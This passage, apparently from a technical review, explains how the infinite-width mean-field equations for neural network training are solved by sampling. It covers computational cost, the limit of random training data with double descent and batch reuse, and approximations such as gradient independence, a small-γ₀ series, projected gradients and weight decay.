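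Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, solved their equations by forward stepping. Their theory describes a network with a few hidden neurons and random high-dimensional data, but its single-neuron process has the same form, with Gaussian drives and a memory of the past. At every step they factorize the covariance matrix of the drives, which takes time of order T³, so a run of T steps takes time of order T⁴. They report that the alternating method takes time of order mT³ for m rounds. With 1,000 time steps and 15 rounds, forward stepping therefore takes about 67 times as long.

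Dandi and colleagues still prefer forward stepping because they find it more stable and reliable. Every step uses the best estimate that the given number of samples allows, whereas the early samples in the alternating method respond to wrong kernels, and the solver has to correct the resulting errors later. The extra factor of T can also be avoided, because the earlier rows of the covariance matrix do not change during the run. Adding a row to the existing factorization takes order T² operations per step, which brings the total back to order T³.

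Forward stepping, however, does not average over rounds, so a low-rank kernel stays low-rank. In a deep network, the method needs more samples than there are input-time pairs. Dandi and colleagues easily met this condition because they drew at least a million samples and ran few steps.

Physicists used both ideas before anyone applied them to deep networks. In 1992 Eissfeller and Opper proposed simulating the process of a single spin in a spin glass, which removes the errors caused by simulating a finite number of spins. Their spins could take only two values, and the correlations of such spins have no closed equation. In 2019 Roy, Biroli, Bunin and Cammarota used a guess-and-repeat scheme for a model of many interacting species in an ecosystem. Bordelon and Pehlevan credit their procedure to a 2020 paper by Manacorda, Schehr and Zamponi on liquids in infinitely many dimensions, and add connections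 between layers. Each layer has its own process and takes its kernels from the neighbouring layers.

### How many samples are enough

The error of a sampled kernel entry is the standard deviation of the averaged quantity divided by √S. For the rectifier example at the end of training, Φ(1, 1) is 1.15, and φ(h)² has a standard deviation of about 2.7 across neurons. With 1,000 samples the error is about 0.085, or seven percent. An error of one percent takes about 54,000 samples, and 0.1 percent takes 5.4 million. A million samples, as in Dandi and colleagues' calculations, would give an error of 0.23 percent.

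The sampling error is smaller for a kernel than for a full distribution, because a kernel averages over the whole population. In the heavy tail of the preactivation distribution, only a few samples fall in each interval of values. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their sampled distributions with those of a trained ReLU network and attributed the visible noise in the theoretical curves to the finite number of samples.

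Sampling noise in Φ changes the covariance of u in the next layer and the predictions, and the changed predictions alter all the samples in the next round. If every round uses new random numbers, the kernels keep fluctuating around the solution by an amount proportional to 1/√S. Reusing the same random numbers in every round lets the iteration converge, but the result still has an error of order 1/√S.

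### What the calculation costs

Bordelon and Pehlevan compare the computational requirements of the full theory with those of training a network of width N. The static kernel in the table is the lazy limit.

| | Network of width N | Static kernel | Full mean-field theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | N² | P² | P²T² |
| Time to compute the kernels | PN²T | P² | P³T³ |
| Time to compute the final predictions | PN²T | P³ | P³T³ |

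The entries give only the scaling, without constant factors. The term P³T³ comes from multiplying PT × PT matrices. The number of samples S is also treated as a constant, though it matters in practice. If the solver handles the linear equations of step 5 separately for each sample, that step takes time proportional to SP³T³.

By either measure, time or memory, the theory is cheaper than the network only if N is larger than PT.

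For 1,000 examples and 1,000 time steps, PT is a million. One kernel then has 10¹² entries, which take 8 terabytes in double precision. A network with three hidden layers needs ten such matrices, Φ and G for each layer and A and B for each of the two connections between hidden layers. Φ and G are symmetric, and A and B are zero unless the second time is earlier than the first, so storing half of the 80 terabytes is enough. Multiplying two of the matrices takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or almost three hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training a network of width 1,000 on these data takes about 10¹² operations, or a hundredth of a second on the same processor. Solving the equations would take less computation than training only if the network had more than a million neurons per layer, and each of its weight matrices would then have over 10¹² entries.

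The calculation is easy for small problems. With 10 examples and 100 time steps, a kernel takes up 8 megabytes of memory, and multiplying two of them requires about 10⁹ operations. This is why comparisons between the full theory and trained nonlinear networks use very few examples.

T is the number of points on the time grid, which can be smaller than the number of gradient steps if the kernels change slowly. The factor P² in the memory comes from training on all the examples at every step. If each step uses one new example, as in Yang and Hu's formulation, the equations involve each example's fields only at that step, and every kernel shrinks to a T × T matrix. For a single pass through 1,000 examples, each kernel then takes 8 megabytes instead of 8 terabytes.

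Predicting outputs for new inputs takes more computation, because the solver has to sample their drives jointly with those of the training inputs. The new inputs do not affect training, since only training examples produce errors. One can therefore solve the equations for the training set first and then add the new inputs a few at a time.

### With one hidden layer, sampling is training a network

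For a network with one hidden layer, the PT × PT matrices are unnecessary because the drives do not change with time. A sample consists of a starting value χ(x) for each training input and a starting output weight ξ. One can start at f = 0 and step S samples forward together, using the one-hidden-layer equations given earlier and computing the kernels Φ and G as averages over the samples.

The sampler follows the same equations as an actual network with S hidden neurons, from random starting points with the same distribution. In the network, the preactivation of neuron n starts at wₙ·x/√D, where wₙ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian weights. Across inputs, these values are jointly Gaussian with covariance x·x′/D, like χ. The neuron's output weight starts as a standard Gaussian, like ξ. Under gradient flow, the neurons of a network of any width obey the same equations for h and z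 as the samples do, and the predictions change according to the chain rule, with kernels averaged over the S neurons.

They differ only in the output at the start. The network's initial output is

f(x, 0) = (1/(γ₀S)) Σₙ zₙ φ(hₙ(x)),

which is not exactly zero at finite S, while the infinite-width theory starts at zero. Sampling the theory is therefore the same as training a network of width S after subtracting its initial output. With ordinary software, one can do this by keeping an untrained copy of the network and subtracting its output from that of the trained one.

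The four neurons from the first section can serve as four samples of the theory. Their kernels are the same, but the sampler's output starts at 0 instead of −0.25. The gap to the target is therefore 1 instead of 1.25, and the output rises at 1.75 per unit of time instead of 2.2.

When x·x/D = 1, the standard deviation of the network's initial output is 0.71/(γ₀√S). With S = 1,000 neurons, it is 0.02 for γ₀ = 1 and 0.22 for γ₀ = 0.1, so subtracting the initial output matters most when feature learning is weak.

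Sampling is thus no more accurate than training a wide network with one hidden layer, because S samples give the same kernel errors as S neurons. It also needs much less computation and memory than the table lists. Each step takes about SP² operations, and the solver stores only the current values of h and z. With 1,000 examples, 1,000 steps and 10,000 samples, this takes about 10¹³ operations and requires storing ten million numbers.

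### Why deeper networks are different

For each sample in the second layer, the sampler draws a new Gaussian history u² whose covariance is the first layer's kernel Φ¹. It does not use the weight matrix that connects individual neurons in successive hidden layers of a network, so a sample in one layer affects the other layer only through averages over samples.

A network's forward and backward passes share a weight matrix, which creates feedback between them. The sampler includes this feedback through the terms with A and B, and step 5 is needed only to compute those terms. Without them, the sampler would give the limit of a different network, whose backward pass starts from separately drawn random weights.

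Multiplying the S values of φ(h¹) by a fixed S × S matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and dividing by √S gives drives u² with the right covariance at all times, without any factorization. A second, independent matrix can produce the backward drives r¹ in the same way, but A and B must still be added separately. If the transpose of the first matrix is used instead, the feedback appears automatically, and the calculation goes back to training a network of width S.

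For deep networks, the sampler's main advantage is that its memory grows in proportion to S, instead of S² as for a network of width S. With 10 examples and 100 time steps, 100,000 histories of one field take 0.8 gigabytes. A network of width 100,000 would have kernel errors of similar size, but each of its hidden weight matrices has 10¹⁰ entries and takes 80 gigabytes. The saving disappears when PT approaches the width, because the histories then take as much space as the weights.

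### Which networks need sampling

Deep networks with nonlinear activations and γ₀ above zero generally need the full procedure, as do networks trained with most alternatives to backpropagation. In their paper on learning rules, Bordelon and Pehlevan apply the sampler to feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights. A substitute g̃ then replaces the true gradient field g in each layer's update. The solver has to track the correlations of g with g̃ and of g̃ with itself, as well as two further response functions. It also draws r jointly with the random drive of g̃. The rounds are otherwise the same, again with β = 0.6.

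Gated linear networks need less, since the solver only has to sample their gate patterns.

Recurrent networks show that nonlinear units alone do not always force sampling. Suppose that each unit decays at a constant rate and receives a random sum of the other units' activations φ(h). If all the connections are independent, a typical unit at infinite size obeys

dh/dt = −h + u(t),

where the covariance of the Gaussian drive u is proportional to ⟨φ(h(t))φ(h(s))⟩. This equation is linear in h and u, so h is Gaussian even if φ is tanh, and each kernel entry is an integral over two Gaussian variables. Recurrent networks are among the examples in Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2026 tutorial, which they chose because the dynamics remain Gaussian.

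If the two connections between each pair of units are correlated, the equation for h gains a memory term, an integral of a response function times φ(h(s)) over earlier times s. Because φ is nonlinear, h is no longer Gaussian and must be sampled. Training a recurrent network with nonlinear units by backpropagation has the same effect, because the backward pass reuses the recurrent weights.

A similar distinction holds for networks trained on random high-dimensional data. The preactivations remain Gaussian if every gradient step uses new Gaussian examples. When training reuses the same examples, the weights come to depend on them, and Dandi and colleagues show that the preactivations then acquire non-Gaussian parts correlated with the targets, so they had to solve their equations by sampling.

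## Averaging over random training data

The theory so far holds the training set fixed and averages only over the initial weights, so the size of its kernels grows with the number of examples. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, one can average over them as well. All the examples are then statistically alike, so one random process can represent them, and the computation needed to solve the equations no longer grows with the size of the training set.

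The theory averages over random training data in the limit where the number of examples P and the number of input coordinates D go to infinity together, with a fixed ratio α = P/D. This ratio is the number of examples per incoming weight of a first-layer neuron. When α is of order one, a network can partly memorise its training set, and its training error falls below its error on new inputs. The equations give both errors. The width can stay fixed or grow along with D.

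| Theory | Examples P and input coordinates D | Neurons per layer N | Average over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | fixed | to infinity | initial weights |
| Random data, small network | to infinity at fixed P/D | fixed | initial weights and data |
| Random data, deep linear network | to infinity at fixed P/D | to infinity at fixed N/D | initial weights and data |

### A typical example and a typical weight

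Take one neuron with weights w and preactivation h = w·x/√D, where the coordinates of the input x are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The target y depends on x only through h* = w*·x/√D, for some hidden direction w*, and perhaps on noise. Let q be the derivative of an example's loss with respect to h. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

−η (√D/P) Σ q x, summed over the training examples.

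Each step multiplies the weights by the input matrix in the forward pass and the values of q by its transpose in the update. Using the random data matrix in both directions creates response functions, just as using a random weight matrix in both directions does in the fixed-data theory.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* states the resulting equations for discrete steps and any fixed number of neurons. For one neuron, a typical training example and a typical weight obey

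h(t) = u(t) − (η/α) Σ R_w(t, s) q(s), summed over s < t

w(t+1) = w(t) − η [Σ R_q(t, s) w(s) + R_q(t, \*) w\*] + η r(t), summed over s ≤ t.

Here w and w\* stand for a single coordinate of the two vectors. The drives u and r are Gaussian processes with mean zero. Their covariances and the response functions are averages over the two processes:

⟨u(t) u(s)⟩ = ⟨w(t) w(s)⟩ and ⟨u(t) h\*⟩ = ⟨w(t) w\*⟩

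⟨r(t) r(s)⟩ = ⟨q(t) q(s)⟩/α

R_w(t, s) = (1/η) ⟨∂w(t)/∂r(s)⟩

R_q(t, s) = ⟨∂q(t)/∂u(s)⟩ and R_q(t, \*) = ⟨∂q(t)/∂h\*⟩.

The process for the example determines the statistics of q, which drive the weight, and the process for the weight determines the statistics of u, which drive the example. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so the equations can be solved forward in time. With several neurons, h, w and q become vectors and the kernels become matrices. For one neuron and 1,000 steps, a kernel takes 8 megabytes, regardless of the number of training examples.

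The drive u has the same distribution as the preactivation on a new input. The preactivation on a training example also has a memory term, because the example influenced the weights. The example changes w by −η(√D/P)qx, which changes its own preactivation by −ηq(x·x)/P. Since x·x is close to D, this change is about −(η/α)q.

One step of linear regression shows the size of the effect. The neuron is linear, with target y = h\*, loss ½(h − y)², starting weights of zero, α = 2 and η = 0.5. The mean square of the coordinates of w\* is 1, so the mean squared error starts at 1. The first step gives w(1) = 0.5w\* + 0.5r, where r has variance ½, so the mean squared error on new inputs is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. For a training example, h(1) = u(1) + 0.25h\*, and the mean squared error is 0.1875, half the error on new inputs. With unlimited data, both errors would be 0.25.

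In 2021 Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved that such equations are exact in the limit. For a fixed number of steps, averages over the training examples converge to averages over the process for h, and averages over the input coordinates converge to averages over the process for w. The version used by *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* requires an activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out the rectifier, and a loss with bounded slope and curvature. Squared error is also allowed if the targets and activations are bounded. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of neurons, so it complements the Tensor Programs results, which apply to fixed data and growing width.

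### Linear regression and double descent

For a linear neuron with squared error, both processes are linear in their drives, so the equations close. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, solved this case for targets with added noise of variance σ². After long training with more examples than weights (α > 1), the errors are

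test error = σ²α/(α − 1) and training error = σ²(1 − 1/α).

With fewer examples than weights (α < 1), the neuron fits the training set exactly, and

test error = (1 − α)E + σ²/(1 − α),

where E is the mean squared distance between the starting weights and the true ones. For σ² = 1 and E = 1, the test error is 1.11 at α = 10, 2 at α = 2, 2.5 at α = 0.5 and 2.01 at α = 0.1. It diverges at α = 1, where the neuron has just enough weights to fit the noise in every label. This rise and fall as the number of weights grows relative to the data is known as double descent. Simulations with 1,000 examples matched the predicted training and test errors.

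The response function explains the term (1 − α)E. The effect of a small change to a weight decays to zero when α > 1, but a fraction 1 − α of it remains permanently when α < 1. This is because gradient descent moves the weights only in the P directions that the training inputs span and leaves their components in the other D − P directions unchanged.

### Deep linear networks on random data

Regression with one neuron involves no feature learning. In 2025 Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the case of a deep linear network with L hidden layers of width N = νD, trained on random Gaussian inputs and a noisy linear target. In the fixed-data equations, each neuron has one preactivation per example. A linear network allows the sum over examples to come first. The vector

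h⁰(t) = (√D/P) Σ Δ(x, t) x,

an average of the training inputs weighted by their errors Δ, passes through the layers in place of the separate inputs. Each neuron then has one forward value h and one backward value g per step, and the kernels are T × T matrices for any number of examples. The equations for the middle layers are

hˡ(t) = uˡ(t) + Σ [Rˡ⁻¹(t, s) + ηγ₀Cˡ⁻¹(t, s)] gˡ(s)

and a matching equation for g, with the sum over earlier steps. C is the correlation of h in the layer below and R is a response function. This has the same form as the fixed-data theory of linear networks. Additional processes describe a typical training error and a typical coordinate of the difference between w\* and the linear function that the network computes. All of them are Gaussian.

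The test error is the sum of a bias, a variance term proportional to 1/ν from limited width, and another proportional to 1/α from limited data. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks with different initial weights and training sets. In the regression example, the test error of 0.375 is a bias of 0.25 plus a data variance of 0.125. Averaging w(1) = 0.5w\* + 0.5r over r, as if over many training sets, leaves 0.5w\* and removes the variance. The 2026 tutorial by Bordelon and Pehlevan uses the same procedure to predict the benefit of ensembles. In a deep network, however, the bias also depends on ν and α, so an ensemble of narrow networks is not as good as a wide one.

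The equations also reproduce how learning rates transfer across widths. When γ₀ stays constant as the width grows, as in µP, wider networks learn faster and the best learning rate hardly changes. Under the usual NTK scaling, γ₀ shrinks like 1/√ν, and the best learning rate rises with the width. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that, in this scaling, the largest stable rate grows like ν¹⁻¹ᐟᴸ when feature learning is strong. With L = 4, the largest stable rate would be 8 times as high for a network 16 times as wide. This rate stops growing once the network is wide enough to train lazily.

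The effects of data and width depend on whether training reuses the same examples or draws new ones at every step. When examples are reused, the gap between training and test error grows gradually, and the test error can rise again if training goes on too long. When every step draws new examples, small batches slow training but don't put a lower limit on the error, provided training is stable.

For residual networks, the best learning rate shifts by several orders of magnitude with depth if the branches keep a constant scale, and hardly at all if the scale is proportional to 1/√L. With the 1/√L scaling, the equations have an infinite-depth limit that still contains the response functions. A backward signal that passes through one block's matrix continues into every block below, and the resulting weight updates add up. This result appears to conflict with the theorem of Yao, Wu and Gao described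 earlier, according to which such corrections vanish in residual networks with the same scaling. Their estimate of the loop's size includes only the update to the layer just below.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also treat inputs whose variance falls off as a power law across directions. This treatment is an approximation that becomes accurate at widths and batch sizes of about 16. The error of a lazy network falls with training time t as t⁻ᵇ, where b is larger for easier targets. For b < 1, the error of a very wide network that learns features falls as t to the power −2b/(1 + b), at any depth. With b = 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps with feature learning and 100 times as many with lazy training. For b ≥ 1, feature learning does not improve the exponent.

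The main limitation is that the network can only represent linear functions. The amount of computation also grows with the number of steps, and a residual network needs about L² response functions because signals are correlated across all its layers.

### Using the same batch twice

With nonlinear neurons, sampling is needed again, and the memory term in h affects what a network can learn as well as how much it overfits. Dandi and colleagues studied networks with a few hidden neurons and fixed output weights, trained on a target that depends on a few directions of the input.

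For the target y = h\*³ − 3h\*, h is independent of h\* at the start of training, so the first step moves the weights towards w\* by an amount proportional to ⟨y h\*⟩ = ⟨h\*⁴⟩ − 3⟨h\*²⟩ = 3 − 3 = 0. If each step uses new examples, the same holds at every step, and the network learns nothing about w\* in any fixed number of steps. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, one at a time, needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target.

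If the second step uses the same examples, each preactivation contains a contribution from its own target through the memory term. The slope of the activation function at h then depends on y, and the second update is proportional to ⟨F(y) h\*⟩ for some nonlinear function F. For example, ⟨y³h\*⟩ = 324, so the update is nonzero if F has a cubic part. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress because, after the first step, the preactivations on the training set depend on the target but the weights have no component along w\*.

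They used the mean-field equations to prove that, under conditions on the activation function and for suitable learning rates, two steps are enough to learn every direction for which some polynomial F gives a nonzero average. In simulations with D = 5,000, 15,000 examples and a single rectifier neuron, the weights became correlated with w\* after two steps on the same batch, but stayed uncorrelated when each step used a new batch. The result disproved a conjecture that such a target would still require about D¹·⁵ examples when batches are reused, which is roughly 350,000 for D = 5,000, ignoring constant factors.

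Symmetry can make the average zero for every F. If y = h\*², any function of y is unchanged when h\* changes sign, so ⟨F(y)h\*⟩ = 0. If the target is the product of three projections, reversing the signs of two of them leaves y unchanged, so no function of y is correlated with any single projection. If the target applies the same increasing function to two projections and adds the results, swapping the projections leaves y unchanged, and the network can learn the sum of the two directions in a few steps but not their difference. Dandi and colleagues proved that, when all the relevant directions have such a symmetry, no fixed number of steps on P = αD examples is enough to learn any of them.

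### Directions that take longer to learn

Real networks learn symmetric targets, although the mean-field equations predict zero correlation with w\* at every fixed time. The equations leave out the small random overlap between the initial weights and w\*, which is of order 1/√D. If the loss curves downwards in that direction, the overlap grows exponentially and reaches order one after a time proportional to log D. At a growth rate of 1, this time is ln √D, which is 4.3 for D = 5,000 and 7.7 for D = 5 million.

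*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* computes when this escape is possible. For one neuron, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) is

(1/P) Σ c x xᵀ, summed over the training examples,

where c is the second derivative of an example's loss with respect to its preactivation. The mean-field process for h gives the joint distribution of c and y after any fixed number of steps. Most eigenvalues of the Hessian form a continuous band. Escape requires a negative eigenvalue z below the band, whose eigenvector has a component along w\*. Such an eigenvalue satisfies

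z = ⟨αc h\*² / (α + c·a(z))⟩,

where a(z) is the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ in the band. With unlimited data this reduces to z = ⟨c h\*²⟩, the mean curvature along w\*. With less data, the band widens and can hide the eigenvalue.

For the target y = h\*², the best known method computes the leading eigenvector of a weighted average of xxᵀ and needs α > 0.5. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method can succeed with less data. A single neuron trained by gradient descent from random weights needs several times as much data. The predictions below use a loss that grows linearly for large errors and cover two activation functions, the smooth rectifier GeLU and a quadratic that levels off for large inputs.

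| Activation function | Threshold α from the Hessian at the start | After 10 steps | Long-time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| Levelled-off quadratic | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The thresholds rise because in the early steps the neuron fits its training examples without learning w\*. This changes the values of c and makes the escape direction harder to separate from the band. To compute each threshold, the solver stepped the equations forward with 900,000 Monte Carlo samples per step and searched over α. In experiments with D between 1,000 and 4,000 and 60 training runs per setting, the share of networks that learned w\* jumped from almost zero to almost one near the predicted thresholds.

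The same calculation explains grokking, in which the test error stays high long after the training error has fallen and then drops. With D = 5,000, a GeLU neuron learned nothing about w\* at α = 5, which is below the threshold. At α = 10 and α = 15 it first overfit, then learned w\* after about 300 and 100 steps respectively. At α = 50 it learned quickly, with a negligible gap between training and test error. The delay is longest just above the threshold, where the negative eigenvalue is barely separated from the band.

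The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, and also the Hessian's long-time limit, assuming the mean-field process converges. The link between this eigenvalue and learning at times of order log D is heuristic but agrees with the simulations.

A network can also learn the hidden direction before it overfits. In 2025, Montanari and Urbani studied wide networks with one hidden layer in the same regime. They found that when the target has a linear correlation with the hidden direction, the network learns that direction within a fixed time and overfits on a slower timescale. Training can therefore be stopped after the useful learning and before most of the memorisation.

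### Corrections for finite training sets

The convergence theorem is exact only in the limit, but *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) starts from an identity that holds at any size. The inputs come from several Gaussian clusters, each belonging to a class. Training repeatedly multiplies by the data matrix and its transpose, so a whole training run is the solution of one large system of equations that is linear in the data. Panahi extends a lemma by Yehoram Gordon, which compares two Gaussian processes through their covariances, to the solutions of such systems.

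The original training run, with some added Gaussian noise, has exactly the same distribution as a second process. The second process replaces the data matrix with independent Gaussian vectors and memory terms, as in the mean-field equations, but its kernels are random and differ from run to run. As the dataset and the input dimension grow, the added noise vanishes and the kernels converge to fixed values, which gives another proof of the mean-field equations. The proof assumes that the steps of the algorithm are Lipschitz continuous and that the kernels concentrate around their averages.

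At finite size, the added noise must be removed differently. Panahi's formulas depend on the square of a parameter z, and the unwanted terms cancel at z² = −1. He conjectures, without proof, that the formulas can be continued to this value. They then predict that the kernels of a single run deviate from their limits by order 1/√P, which shifts averages over many runs by order 1/P. For P = 2,000, these are about 2 percent and 0.05 percent, up to constant factors. With 2,000 examples and 2,000 input coordinates, the predicted variance between runs was close to that of 100,000 simulated runs for a smooth version of the rectifier, but the method was inaccurate for the rectifier itself. Panahi expects mean-field theory to fail when the number of training steps or neurons grows with the dataset, because the corrections then add up.

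### What Gaussian inputs leave out

Most of these results assume inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. Two such inputs are almost orthogonal, with x·x′/D of order 1/√D, and no direction in input space stands out, so the network has to find the relevant direction from the targets alone. In photographs and text, the coordinates are strongly correlated, many examples resemble one another, and the directions in which the inputs vary most may be related to the target. A threshold such as six examples per dimension is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much data a practical task requires.

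The theory's mechanisms may carry over to real data better than its numerical predictions. Dandi and colleagues point out that their argument for hidden progress does not depend on Gaussian inputs. Real datasets contain many near-duplicates, so even a single pass through the data partly reuses examples. Dandi and colleagues expect their theory to describe such training better than one that assumes independent inputs. Power-law variances and Gaussian clusters bring the theory closer to real data, but the power-law treatment is approximate and limited to linear networks, and Panahi's example has a single neuron. The fixed-data theory can take any real dataset as it is.

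## Approximations and reformulations that avoid or simplify the sampling

Averaging over random data makes the equations smaller, but their solution then describes typical data. For a particular dataset, solving the equations of a nonlinear network with several hidden layers still requires the alternating Monte Carlo algorithm, which uses PT × PT kernels and calculates derivatives for every sample. Researchers have tried to avoid or simplify this calculation by approximating the equations, training the network with a rule that has a simpler limit, computing only the end of training, or describing the limit without histories.

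### Independent forward and backward weights

The simplest approximation sets the response functions A and B to zero. This treats the backward pass as if it used a separately drawn random matrix instead of the transpose of the forward one, an assumption called gradient independence. Theorists used it to study how signals travel through lazy networks, where it is harmless because A and B enter the equations multiplied by γ₀, which goes to zero in the lazy limit.

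Setting A = B = 0 makes the random parts of h and z independent Gaussian processes once the kernels are known. The sampler can then skip the derivative calculation, its most computationally intensive step, but it must still sample the histories and store kernels of the same size. For one hidden layer, this introduces no error because A and B are already zero.

The error in deeper networks is easiest to calculate for linear neurons. Take L hidden layers, a single training input with x·x/D = 1 and a small γ₀. Solving the equations layer by layer gives, to lowest order,

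Aˡ(t, s) = l Δ(s) and Bˡ(t, s) = (L − l) Δ(s).

Each layer adds one more Δ to the response it receives from its neighbour. In the last hidden layer, the learned part of h is therefore L times as large as the direct effect of the weight updates. With τ for γ₀ times the accumulated error, the neural tangent kernel becomes

K = (L + 1)(1 + cτ²), where c = L(L + 1)(L + 2)/3.

Gradient independence leaves out the response functions, which gives c = 2L. This is correct for one hidden layer, but it gives 4 instead of 8 for two hidden layers and 10 instead of 70 for five. The approximation therefore misses half of the first change in the kernel at two hidden layers and six sevenths at five.

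### A series in the feature-learning strength

A second approximation keeps A and B but assumes that γ₀ is small. If γ₀, r, z and g all change sign together, the mean-field equations stay the same, and r has the same distribution as −r. The kernels can therefore depend on γ₀ only through its square, and the feature kernel has the series

Φ = Φ₀ + γ₀²Φ₂ + γ₀⁴Φ₄ + …,

where Φ₀ is the lazy kernel. The gradient kernel has a series of the same form. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate the term of order γ₀². They insert the errors of the lazy network into the equations, so the correction requires no alternation between kernels and samples. The averages that remain are over the Gaussian fields of the lazy network. Time enters only through the accumulated error of each example and one further integral for each pair of examples, which makes P(P + 1) functions of time.

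This calculation takes time and memory of order P⁴T, because the correction for each pair of inputs depends on the errors of every other pair. For P = 100 examples and T = 1,000 time steps, it takes about 10¹¹ operations, compared with 10¹⁵ for the full theory, but uses ten times as much memory. When T is much smaller than √P, solving the full theory is faster.

The size of the correction depends on depth. A lazy linear network with L hidden layers, one input and target y accumulates a total error of y/(L + 1). By the end of training the kernel has therefore grown, relative to its starting value, by

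L(L + 2)γ₀²y² / (3(L + 1)),

which approaches Lγ₀²y²/3 in deep networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan find the same scaling, with a relative change proportional to Lγ₀². (For a single input, however, the explicit formula that they print for deep linear networks gives c = 2L, the value without response functions.) A deeper network needs a smaller γ₀ for the series to be accurate.

In the exactly solvable network with one hidden layer, the final feature kernel along the target direction is √(1 + γ₀²) for uncorrelated inputs and y = 1. The series approximates it as 1 + γ₀²/2, which is much too large when γ₀ is large.

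| γ₀ | Exact kernel | Series to order γ₀² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.044 | 1.045 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 51 |

The series overshoots because it uses the errors of the lazy network. In the real network, the growing kernel removes the error sooner, which limits the kernel's growth.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the full theory, the lazy kernel and both approximations against a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples at γ₀ = 1. Because the network was linear, the full theory needed no sampling, so the comparison was free of Monte Carlo noise. Neither the lazy kernel nor the two approximations followed the measured loss curve. Bordelon and Pehlevan also varied γ₀ and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual feature kernels, averaged over the layers. All the theories agree at γ₀ = 0, but only the full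 theory stayed accurate over a wide range of γ₀.

The calculations above suggest why. At five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, gradient independence omits most of the change in the kernel. The series predicts that K almost triples for a single input with target 1, which is far too large for a first correction. The test covers only one depth and one dataset. If the plotted series used the printed formula, some of the series' error also comes from the missing response terms. Even so, the test is a good reason to use either shortcut only when features move little.

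### Projecting the gradient

Yang and Hu's exact infinite-width limit was also hard to compute, and they could follow it for only a few training steps. To show feature learning on real tasks, such as learning word representations, they used simpler architectures. In *Efficient Computation of Deep, Nonlinear, Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, Yang, Santacroce and Hu (2022) changed the training rule instead. They project the gradient onto a low-dimensional subspace before each update and take the infinite-width limit of this projected gradient descent.

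A single step shows what the projection achieves. Suppose a rectifier neuron starts with preactivation u and pre-gradient r, both standard Gaussian, and the first update changes its preactivation to

h = u + c φ′(u) r

for some constant c. The next step applies φ and φ′ to this expression, and the step after that applies them to the result. After T steps, each kernel entry is an average of functions nested about T deep, and no formula exists for it.

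Now project the update, as a vector with one entry per neuron, onto the two directions given by the layer's values of u and of r. Its component along u is zero, since r averages to zero independently of u. Its component along r is ⟨φ′(u)r²⟩ = ½, so

h = u + (c/2) r.

This is again Gaussian, so the two-variable formulas for the rectifier give the kernels exactly after any number of further steps, as long as the updates stay in the same subspace.

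In the same example, ordinary gradient descent moves half of the neurons by cr and leaves the rest in place, whereas projected training moves every neuron by cr/2. Under projected training, neurons therefore cannot specialise according to whether they are on or off, so they do not develop the heavy-tailed preactivations of strongly trained rectifier networks.

Yang and colleagues prove that the finite network converges to the projected limit as the width grows. The limit is roughly another multilayer network. Each training step appends new gradients to its weights, so its memory grows at least in proportion to the number of steps T and its running time at least in proportion to T².

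Yang and colleagues tested the projected limit on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Omniglot (handwritten characters). Until then, feature-learning limits had matched finite networks on standard datasets only for linear models with one hidden layer. On both datasets the projected limit outperformed the NTK and finite networks trained without projection, so projection did not prevent useful feature learning on these tasks. However, its higher accuracy does not mean that it predicts ordinary training, where the kernels and distributions of neurons can be different.

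### Weight decay and the final kernel

Often only the predictions at the end of training matter. Weight decay, which continually shrinks every weight at a rate λ, makes it possible to express them through the final kernel. The weights θ then obey

dθ/dt = −γ²∇(loss) − λθ.

Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a constant a multiplies the output by a^κ. A rectifier network with L hidden layers and no bias terms has this property with κ = L + 1. Shrinking the weights at rate λ then shrinks the output at rate λκ, and the prediction obeys

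df(x, t)/dt = Σ K(x, x′; t) Δ(x′, t) − λκ f(x, t).

If training converges, the left side goes to zero. For squared error, Δ = y − f, and solving for the predictions gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λκI)⁻¹ y,

where K is the final NTK on the training inputs and k(x) contains its values between x and those inputs. This is kernel regression with the kernel that the network has learned. Its effective regularisation λκ increases with depth. Without weight decay, the final prediction is an integral of K times the error over the whole of training, so the final kernel alone does not determine it.

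The rectifier example with one input x = 1 and target 1 has a simple end state. Neurons that are off receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them to zero. Neurons that are on obey

dh/dt = γ₀Δz − λh and dz/dt = γ₀Δh − λz.

They settle at a nonzero value only if h = z and γ₀Δ = λ, so the remaining error is λ/γ₀. Since f = ⟨h²⟩/γ₀ over the active neurons, the feature and gradient kernels both equal γ₀ − λ. For γ₀ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the final NTK is 1.8 and the output is 0.9, which matches the regression formula, 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2).

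If γ₀ is smaller than λ, every weight decays to zero, and so does the network's output. This always happens to a lazy network at infinite width, because its learned weight changes are too small to balance the decay. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained rectifier networks of width 1,000 with λ = 1 and found that the final loss fell as γ₀ increased.

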